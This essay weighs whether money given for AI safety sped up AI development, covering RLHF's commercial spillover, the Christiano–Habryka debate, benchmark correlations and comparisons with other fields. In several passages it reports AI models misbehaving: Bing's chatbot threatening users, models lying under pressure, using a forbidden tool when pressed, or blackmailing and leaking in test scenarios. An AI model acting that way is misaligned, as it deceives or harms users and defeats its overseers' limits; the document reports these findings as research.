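Whether Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic brought the danger he fears closer depends on what would have happened without them. Safety-motivated money could have sped up AI by funding laboratories, attracting talented people to the field, creating another competitor, or supporting safety research that also made AI more useful. The counterfactual is different for each route, and good evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

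### Whether the laboratories would have found other money

A grant or investment can speed up AI by keeping a laboratory going, but only if nobody else would have provided the money at about the same time. This is most plausible for DeepMind, because in 2010 few investors wanted to fund a company that had no product and aimed to build human-level AI. But we can't tell how much of DeepMind's early money came from people worried about safety.

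OpenAI had $1 billion in pledges more than a year before Open Philanthropy's grant, so OpenAI would have existed without it. The grant may have let OpenAI hire people or buy computing power sooner, but it was much smaller than Microsoft's first investment, in 2019.

Tallinn has told critics of his Anthropic investment that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capital, perhaps on better terms. He thinks the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to dominate their early strategy. He has an interest in believing this, but other groups that left OpenAI did raise venture money. FTX's $500 million in April 2022 may have been harder to replace, because investors had not yet seen how many people would use a product like ChatGPT.

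### How warnings can recruit builders

People who warn that a technology could transform or destroy the world also tell ambitious listeners that it is worth working on. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj compares them to Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a chain reaction could make a bomb and at first kept his findings to himself. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes the claim that ideas from the safety community played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this had a large effect on how soon powerful AI arrives.

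The counterfactual is a world in which the founders and their staff never heard the warnings. Some of them would have worked on AI anyway. Shane Legg, for example, finished a doctorate on machine superintelligence two years before he co-founded DeepMind. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* also objects that critics who imagine AI without the safety community tend to remove the speed-up but assume that companies would still have cared about safety.

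It is hard to say how much the money contributed, since books and conversations did a lot of the recruiting. Donors paid for conferences, fellowships and career advice, including from 80,000 Hours, a charity that has recommended jobs at Anthropic to engineers. The effect was probably largest in the early 2010s, when hardly anyone else took human-level AI seriously. Big laboratories now have thousands of applicants, so one more engineer who joins after reading about AI risk probably makes less difference.

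### What an extra competitor changes

A new rival speeds up AI if it leads other companies to release products sooner or spend more. ChatGPT had that effect on Google. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only when ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red". Hao also reports that Chinese companies did not invest heavily in such models until ChatGPT came out.

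Whether Tallinn's 2021 investment in Anthropic sped up AI capabilities depends on what Anthropic added. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that because few companies are really at the frontier and each one makes the others hurry, Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little", though not that much. By 2026 the frontier looked even narrower. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI and says the contest between them is too close to call. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have had a large enough lead to be more cautious, if it wanted to.

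However, without that money, Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster, or started much the same company with other people's money. Google and the Chinese laboratories would also still be competing. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". That is a politician's justification more than a forecast, but it suggests that one fewer American company would not have ended the race. Anthropic didn't start the consumer race either. According to henryaj, it had shown Claude privately to testers before ChatGPT came out.

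### How safety teams developed RLHF

The best-documented case of capability spillover, a gain in what AI can do that comes from safety work, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person looks at two answers from a model and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

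e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance. Developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for changing its writing too much.

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, introduced the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots using human judgments of less than 1% of what the programs did. Christiano wanted a way to teach AI goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI went towards general costs, so nobody can trace particular dollars to this work.

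OpenAI later applied RLHF to language models. Its 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF had made the smaller model much better at doing what people asked, which is what customers pay for, though it knew no more than the larger one. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

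### Christiano's defence and the replies to it

Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that safety researchers need to try simple solutions before they can study how those solutions fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients as RLHF. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical.

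He also thought the harm was small, because companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and someone would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He argued that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. In what he called a wild guess, he estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 accounted for a few tenths of a percent of AI progress and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

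Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, replied that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved too, and that people were mostly surprised by abilities GPT-3 already had, which they noticed because ChatGPT was free and easy to talk to.

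When Habryka and Christiano compared figures, all of them estimates rather than measurements, they disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that the ChatGPT release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building human-level AI and that a race between Google and Microsoft could do further damage. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks on his figures.

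Two pieces of evidence came up in the exchange, and neither settles the question. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and had trained a later version with a reward model. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. But the earlier version had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison tests only the last step of the method, and OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two versions.

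The other piece of evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

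One critic argued that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most research. He is right, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If another group would have developed RLHF a year later, safety researchers gained a year's head start and companies gained up to a year of better products.

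Habryka also doubted that others would have developed RLHF so soon. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI, he knew of no laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the method was inevitable, though the roughly two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave other laboratories little time to develop it independently.

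Christiano thought his critics would have a better argument for harm if they focused on "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models". Hao's history supports him. She reports that Amodei wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people, and teamed up with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT. A demonstration of an improved GPT-2 helped win over Bill Gates, the last person at Microsoft who doubted that it should invest in OpenAI. For GPT-3, Amodei then insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, although some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually.

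At least one Anthropic employee considers Hao an unreliable source on the company. Safety researchers pushed for scale, but so did Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. Google's language researchers had invented the transformer, the design that GPT models use, without AI risk in mind. Still, this seems to be the most damaging part of the record, because people who feared powerful AI chose the faster of two options.

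### What Ren and colleagues measured

If safety and capabilities are hard to separate, donors who fund safety research may get advances in capabilities instead. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to distinguish the two. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varied most across the models. This single sum, which they called the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation.

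For each safety test they calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the same models. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if they are reversed. They scored every test so that higher meant safer, and treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%.

| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
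|---|---|---|---|
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |

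Scores on about half the safety tests closely tracked models' capabilities. The formula used to score a test could matter more than its subject. For example, of two measures of whether models know how sure to be, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other only 20.1%, because the Brier score also rewards a model for being right.

Ren and colleagues worried mainly about capabilities work being labeled as safety. A company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety. Researchers can also describe ordinary capabilities work as safety to please grant-makers, much as physicists and chemists adopted the word "nanotechnology". If this is common, some safety-motivated money paid for capabilities work directly, rather than contributing to it through spillover from safety research.

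### What later studies found

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the same work, warned that the correlations could change. TruthfulQA scores had tracked capabilities less closely when models were weaker, and the summary suggested that sycophancy scores might also come to track capabilities more closely as models improve.

Tests of how models behave, as opposed to what they know, have mostly continued to find that greater capability brings little safety. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) put models under pressure to lie and found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −59.9% between computing power and honesty across 27 models. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models a safe tool that always failed and a forbidden one that worked, then sent increasingly urgent messages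 about finishing the task. A model's capability had almost no relation to whether it used the forbidden tool (a correlation of about 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1).

More capable models sometimes do worse on safety, even when they come from the same company. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 tests and found preliminary signs in several that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

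*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to rely on any one of these numbers. In its first set of models, those with more general knowledge tended to do better at tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but avoided blackmail and leaking less often in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Extending the second comparison from 21 models to 40 weakened the correlation to −0.16, though the margin of error still included −0.44. Two safety tests appeared to trade off against each other across seven models (−0.64), but the correlation vanished with 18.

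### Why a correlation can't show spillover

None of this shows that safety research speeds up capabilities. A larger model trained on more text can answer more questions about ethics, so its ETHICS score rises even if the company does no safety research. In that case capabilities raise the safety score, which is the reverse of safety research spilling over into capabilities. A rich company may also buy more computing power and hire more safety staff, so its budget raises both scores.

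*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how much other factors can contribute to a correlation. Across ten models and ten languages, scores on a general-knowledge test correlated at +0.84 with a measure of cultural sensitivity. The correlation fell to +0.23 after the researchers removed the average for each model and each language. Most of the link came from some models and some languages scoring higher on both measures.

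A low correlation does not rule out that safety research sped up capabilities, either. RLHF could make a product attractive enough to bring in billions of dollars for the next model without changing scores on jailbreak tests. Benchmarks would not measure this effect because it comes through sales and investment.

Researchers could measure the technical part of spillover by applying a safety method to one copy of a model and comparing it with an unchanged copy. OpenAI's comparison of large and small models came fairly close to this. But researchers would still have to estimate how long other companies would have taken to find the same method, which depends on people and firms.

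### A break-even calculation

Suppose a laboratory brings a dangerous capability forward by six months but makes it less risky when it arrives. Whether the laboratory did good on balance depends on three quantities:

- *a* is the number of months by which it brings the capability forward.
- *s* is how much each month of extra preparation would have lowered the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points.
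- *b* is how much the laboratory's own work lowers that risk, also in percentage points.

The change in risk is *a* × *s* − *b*, so the laboratory leaves risk unchanged when *b* equals *a* × *s*. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | *a* (months) | *s* (points a month) | *b* (points) | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 point lower |
| The laboratory's safety work achieves half as much | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 point higher |
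| Others would have got there a month later, with no such safeguards | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 points lower |
| Others would have got there a month later, with nearly the same safeguards | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 points higher |
| Fast progress shrinks the time gained | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 points lower |
| Fast progress makes each month more valuable | 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 points higher |
| Fast progress does both | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 point lower |

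The original level of risk doesn't affect whether the risk rises or falls. The starting case lowers it by one percentage point, whether from 20% to 19% or from 50% to 49%. The claim that others would soon have built the same systems supports the laboratory's case only if those others would have been less careful. If they would have adopted much the same safeguards, both the harm and the benefit are close to zero.

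Fast progress can make the laboratory's effect on AI timelines either less or more harmful. Suppose the laboratory contributes a fixed amount of technical work. If the whole industry moves three times as fast, rivals could do that work in two months instead of six, so the laboratory brings AI advances forward by less time. But each lost month may matter more, because researchers could have used it to study systems close to the dangerous ones, with help from AI. Governments also don't speed up when the industry does. If a legislature needs a year to pass a law and only a year remains, losing six months could prevent it from passing the law in time.

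AI progress showed signs of speeding up in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model might show six months of progress in two months on one measure of the tasks AI can finish, though he warned that a single result could be a fluke. Anthropic reported that its staff thought the model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what that figure means, and says that, if literally true, it would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. If AI now speeds up AI research, a laboratory with an early six-month lead could widen it.

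Nobody knows *b*, and current tests are a poor way to estimate it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had already identified, and 79% relied on pass or fail rates. These rates count a rude answer and instructions for making a weapon as equal failures, so a ten-point gain on such a test could mean almost any change in the risk of catastrophe.

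### The case for and against safety-minded laboratories at the frontier

Supporters of safety-minded laboratories assume that somebody will build powerful AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* argues that it would be better for one team to have a clear lead, because that team could study safety at its own pace and release nothing until it was ready. A campaign to shame AI companies would mainly hurt the companies that respond to it, and the less careful ones would catch up. On this view, if Anthropic had never existed, the leading company might publish less about its models' failures and cooperate less with government testers.

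Tallinn also argues that his shares are worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety groups most need his donations. He admits that this arrangement works badly if he can't sell the shares in time. Anthropic's flotation should make selling easier, but by his own account of the danger, there may be only a few years left to spend the money.

Critics reply that a careful laboratory has to race to get a lead and then keep racing to hold it. Hao reports that Amodei used the argument for a lead at OpenAI, where he wanted to build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and the model's success helped persuade researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to ask for bigger models of their own. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were too close to separate, and neither had the comfortable lead that was supposed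 to allow them to be cautious. Supporters can still offer the different and more modest defence that Anthropic is better than whoever would have taken its place.

The inevitability argument is also weaker for 2019 than for 2023. By 2023 dozens of companies wanted to build large language models, so adding or removing one made little difference. In 2019 very few did, and Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley nobody but OpenAI was ready to spend so heavily on scale before ChatGPT. Christiano would reply that cheaper chips and better methods were going to make such models attractive whoever was in charge, and that the public would have noticed them by GPT-4 at the latest. On the evidence so far, money given or invested after about 2021 probably had little effect on the pace of progress, while the people and money that shaped OpenAI before GPT-3 could have had a much larger one.

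### What nobody has measured

Estimates of the speed-up range from a few days to several years, partly because they cover different things. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers one researcher's work, and the 1 to 16 weeks that he and Habryka discussed covers one product. Some critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but much of the responsibility for that would fall on Musk, Altman and Microsoft, not just on donors who were worried about safety.

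Researchers have not counted the people who came to AI because of warnings about it and then worked on capabilities, though career histories would allow a rough count. No one has established when a laboratory with no ties to the team behind the 2017 paper first planned to use RLHF. Internal records from Google or Meta might show that, and a serious plan from before November 2022 would strengthen Christiano's case considerably. The value of an extra month of preparation is harder to estimate because it depends on what safety researchers and governments would have done with the time.

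## Comparing the four fields: what protected founding goals, and how far the lessons reach AI

Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017. On 26 April, *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) announced a study of how earlier donors had helped young fields grow. Muehlhauser covered bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy, choosing cases partly because they resembled AI-risk research and partly because good sources existed. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the OpenAI grant don't mention the study.

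### What earlier comparisons found

Muehlhauser's main finding is that ordinary methods such as conferences and fellowships often work for growing a field. He paid much less attention to whether fields keep their purpose, so by his measure the NNI's version of nanotechnology is a success.

He studied bioethics most closely. Donors spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and probably helped move authority over medical ethics from doctors to a new profession. He thinks the donors were lucky that American doctors had neglected the subject. Drexler did not have this advantage with chemists.

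In the full study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Like Drexler's allies, cryonics advocates sought publicity early and antagonised the scientists they needed. According to one cryonicist, societies of cryobiologists changed their rules to keep cryonics supporters from joining. Some chemists wrongly suspected that Drexler's publicity had raised a lot of money. But Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this made a difference, and he acknowledged that doubts about feasibility might fully explain why both fields stayed small. He also credits President Bush with creating the NNI in 2003, although Clinton had announced it in 2000.

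His most useful case for a donor who wants a goal to last is the conservative legal movement, which he draws from a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. The movement's early law firms depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention would help their own companies. Michael Horowitz pointed this out in a 1980 report, and foundations moved their money to groups that depended less on business. So donors can notice that a goal is slipping and respond, at least while they still supply much of the money.

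Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment asked the narrower question of how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining. They called a field self-sustaining if it could attract money and experts without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. They chose ten fields, including AI, fusion power and cultured meat. They recorded which of 29 factors, such as an early prototype or a prestigious advocate, were present in each field each year, usually from 1920 to 2020. They judged that eight of the fields had become self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years.

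Molecular manufacturing and a programme to reverse ageing had not become self-sustaining. Both lacked prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, whereas the other eight had prototypes and no such opposition by the time they became self-sustaining. Snodin and Kinniment believed that both fields had received over $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from risk-tolerant funders for a decade or more, so money alone wasn't enough. Their funding estimate is hard to reconcile with GiveWell's failure to find any focused research on molecular manufacturing in 2015, though they may have counted related work that GiveWell left out.

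Cultured meat took 63 years to become self-sustaining, by far the longest of the eight fields. Snodin and Kinniment thought it could still have faded away in 2010, after the Dutch government stopped funding it, but judged it self-sustaining by the time of Post's hamburger in 2013. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, they give much of the credit to a few people, particularly Matheny. Start-ups and investors also began to take the lead in 2013, but Snodin and Kinniment didn't ask whether a field's new funders shared its founders' aims.

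Their evidence is also thin. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, mostly searching online, and the same person recorded the factors and chose the year of success. Snodin found the statistical link between the factors and success suspiciously strong in exactly that year, and warned that none of their results establish causation.

### Nine goals and four checks

Neither study covers what happened to founding goals, so the table applies the four checks to the goals in this comparison.

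| Goal | Did the founders write it down? | Share of the money | Who still works for it? | Has anyone achieved it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | Yes, from 1986 | Almost none | An Ottawa company and a few others | No, but researchers can place pairs of carbon atoms |
| Preparing for its dangers | Yes, from 1986 | Tiny, since most safety research is on toxic particles | Foresight, with a broader mission | No |
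| Sparing animals | Yes, in 2004 | Most investment went to companies that grow meat | GFI, New Harvest and some companies | Barely |
| Open science in cultured meat | Only later | About 0.5% in nonprofit grants, plus public research | New Harvest, GFI and Tufts | Partly |
| Cheap malaria drugs | Yes, in 2004 | All of one $64 million project | PATH | Yes, but mostly without the yeast |
| Open genetic parts | Only later | No figures | BioBricks Foundation and Addgene | Partly |
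| Biosafety | In a 2006 draft | Under 1% of US funding, without suppliers' own spending | IBBIS, Sentinel and iGEM | Partly, through screening rules |
| Safe AI | Yes | No reliable total | Nonprofits, government institutes and company teams | It has no end point |
| Public control of AI | Only loosely | No meaningful figure | OpenAI Foundation and two attorneys general | Partly |

The last goal is the vaguest, because OpenAI's early promises to benefit humanity never gave the public a vote.

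Every founding goal still has somebody working for it, so having advocates barely separates the goals that succeeded from those that failed. Putting a goal in writing early didn't help much either. Foresight had a written goal from the start and lost almost all the money, while biosafety, which appeared only in an unsigned draft, ended up in federal policy.

### Contracts and licences

The access contracts for the malaria drug worked as written, but none required anyone to buy the product, so production stopped when farmers undercut its price.

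The gap remains. PATH's *Semi-synthetic artemisinin for malaria treatment* reports that one country produces 97% of the artemisinin in global health supply chains. Since 2022 PATH has pressed for a mix of farmed and factory-made supplies, but drug makers say the incentives don't cover the difference in price. PATH compares the factory-made version to fire insurance, which people have to buy before the fire. A donor who wants that insurance would need to negotiate cheap licences and either pay for standby production or guarantee a volume of sales.

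Open licences such as the BioBrick agreement are harder to undo, because a later owner can't take a shared part back, but people can keep their most valuable work out of the agreement. New Harvest practised openness by refusing to sign confidentiality agreements, and in 2025 one newer company refused it a visit for that reason.

Companies' technology became more widely available after they failed. SCiFi Foods had raised $40 million before GFI bought its cells at auction, and Tufts plans to share them with very few restrictions. In Tufts Now's *Tufts’ new cell bank makes cultivated-meat tech public* (2025), Meera Zassenhaus, who works at the Tufts centre, calls this "composting intellectual property". It is a good way to rescue knowledge, but it works only once investors have stopped expecting to profit from that knowledge.

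### Shares and board seats

In July 2014 Isha Datar gave New Harvest her shares in the milk company that became Perfect Day, which she had co-founded with two others. New Harvest's *Perfect Day Foods* describes the shares as an endowment. But its *Stock in Perfect Day Foods and The EVERY Company* states that New Harvest has no board seat or other influence over either company it helped to found. The shares also did not prevent the cash crisis of 2022, and New Harvest put its Perfect Day stock up for sale only that December. Shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, and a downturn can deter both donors and buyers.

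The OpenAI Foundation is far richer than New Harvest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its grants for 2025 at about $41 million, about one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI only completed its restructuring that October. The Foundation also has a much larger conflict of interest than New Harvest ever faced, since anything that slows OpenAI down could reduce the money available for the Foundation's charitable work.

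Unlike New Harvest, the OpenAI Foundation has control as well as shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that a special "Class N" share would let the Foundation keep control of the company's board even if it sold its whole 26% stake. This improves on ordinary shares because a nonprofit can spend its wealth without losing its vote.

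The people who use that vote matter just as much. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' website, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of the two is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California. The donors' grants did not require his appointment. California's attorney general obtained the agreement after a year and a half of what his statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), calls a "robust investigation."

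A vacant board seat can also weaken control. In October 2026, before Anthropic's flotation, its Trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of those four seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the Trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, he would have decided the vote.

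### Nonprofits and governments

Independent nonprofits could preserve a field's founding goals but had little power to make others follow them. In New Harvest's *“Cellular Agriculture” turns 10* (2025), Datar recalls that she began to lose faith in the field in 2020, when GOOD Meat won the first approval to sell cultured meat. The regulatory documents showed that the company still used fetal bovine serum, which comes from the blood of unborn calves. Datar had no product to sell, so she could say this publicly, but she could not make the company stop using the serum.

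She found some founders more committed than she had feared. At a party for Mission Barns, which had just won US approvals, its chief executive talked about slaughtered animals and crated pigs rather than the market. His speech is weak evidence of what the company will do under pressure, but it suggests that founders had hidden their motives from investors more than they had lost them.

Nonprofits did better when they could offer something others needed. IBBIS gives DNA suppliers free screening software, and GFI could outbid other buyers for SCiFi's cells. New Harvest has turned to public money, and by 2025 it had joined a European project with 35 partners in 17 countries.

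Public funding protects a goal only if officials make that goal a condition of the money. The NNI was well funded but didn't spend its money on molecular manufacturing. By contrast, US funding rules now require researchers to buy DNA from approved suppliers. A government that buys shares may get no more protection than any other investor. Meatable closed even though its shareholders, according to AgFunderNews, included the Dutch state's Invest-NL.

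### Whether feasible goals simply survived

A simpler explanation is that feasible goals survived and infeasible ones did not, whatever the founders did to protect them. Nanotechnology offers some support for this. While Drexler was looking for backers, the chemist Ned Seeman spent about twenty years learning to build structures out of DNA. Snodin judged that Seeman's field became self-sustaining in 2001, partly because of the NNI. So the NNI passed over Drexler's machines but helped a neighbouring field that had laboratory results. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields and found that new tools and methods set them off.

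Feasibility doesn't explain the other cases nearly as well. Sharing genetic parts is easy, but most universities haven't made it standard practice. Studying how to control a molecular factory takes only a desk and a modest salary, but hardly anyone has paid for it. The yeast worked, but its tanks stood idle. Anthropic could have kept its original promise to pause. Meanwhile, investment in cultured meat peaked in 2021, the same year Humbird's model raised serious doubts about its cost.

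Feasibility also depends partly on money. Researchers need money to build a prototype, but funders want to see one first. The Ottawa team began to answer Smalley's objection only after it got funding for the experiments.

A better predictor of whether a founding goal survives is whether someone with money or legal power wanted it for their own reasons. Muehlhauser thinks neoliberalism may have succeeded mainly because its policies favour big companies and rich people, who could afford to promote it. Governments and suppliers backed DNA screening in this way, but open parts had no such backers. A goal can also survive with the support of many small donors, which is how environmentalism and animal advocacy grew even though much of their work earns nobody a profit.

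This explanation can become circular, because it is easy to find a powerful ally for any goal after it has survived. Screening is less open to this objection, because suppliers formed their consortium in 2009, well before the government required anything of researchers.

For AI, this suggests that companies will keep paying for the kinds of safety customers want, such as models that follow instructions and don't embarrass their owners, but that measures that delay a product will need outside pressure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's records mostly fit this, apart from Anthropic's recent voluntary delay.

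### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Cultured meat companies delivered much less than they promised, and the founders' goal suffered when progress was slow and investors left. AI companies did deliver, and for a donor who fears powerful AI, their speed is part of the danger. A collapse in investment might even help by giving researchers and governments more time, though safety teams would also lose their budgets. Advice on raising commercial money and reaching the market sooner would therefore be sensible for cultured meat but could do harm in AI.

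The malaria donors wanted a product, too. AI safety donors want a product to be safe, and some would prefer it to arrive later or not at all. They are more like Foresight when it tried to prepare for molecular machines, or the people who wanted suppliers to screen DNA orders. Screening is the more encouraging precedent, but a supplier that refuses a suspicious order loses only one sale, while an AI company that stops training new models may lose its whole business to a rival.

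Donors also came to AI late. Kinniment dates the field's establishment to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, after wartime computing had interested governments in thinking machines. Six decades later, Open Philanthropy was looking for a leading AI company to work with, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Other people were already building the technology, and Karnofsky planned to influence it by visiting OpenAI about once a week and encouraging work on safety and policy.

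It therefore makes little sense to say that AI as a whole lost a founding goal of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had that goal, and so did AI safety research, a smaller field that donors did help to start. This field may be the best match for nanotechnology, because its name now has commercial value and companies can apply it to work they would have done anyway.

In AI, the founding goals can conflict with each other. New Harvest could support both humane meat and open science without much trouble, but OpenAI became less open partly for the sake of safety. Anthropic's structure involves a similar choice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that the structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but also leaves decisions that affect millions of users to a small group. Someone who cares about safety might accept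 that trade-off, but someone who wants public control would not.

Mistakes may also be harder to repair in AI. When a cultured meat company fails, its cells can stay frozen until a nonprofit raises the money to buy them. If a laboratory's work makes a dangerous AI system arrive months sooner, nobody can recover that time.

### Why nine goals can't settle much

The nine goals come from only four fields, all selected because donors or advocates were prominent and something happened to their aims. Fields where the founders quietly got what they wanted are less likely to attract attention. Snodin and Kinniment had the opposite problem, struggling to find fields that had started to grow and then failed. They suspected they knew of their two examples only through futurist circles.

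The cases aren't independent either. Matheny founded New Harvest and later became one of Anthropic's first trustees. Christiano advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI, helped develop RLHF, served on Anthropic's Trust and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, commissioned Humbird's cost model and published Muehlhauser's study. People who knew each other may have repeated the same ideas and mistakes in several fields, so similar outcomes in two fields may count as less than two separate pieces of evidence.

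Screening also had several advantages, and one case can't show which mattered most. Most of the protections appear in only one or two fields. Organisations often adopted them when their goals were already under strain, so a comparison of outcomes could make a useful protection look harmful.

A different selection of fields might have made commerce look much better. RNA vaccines, another of Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields, stalled in the 1990s because of deadly side effects in animals. Two scientists worked on the problem for about a decade and by 2005 had found a way to avoid the worst inflammation. Companies then became interested and developed many of the experimental treatments that the field's founders had wanted.
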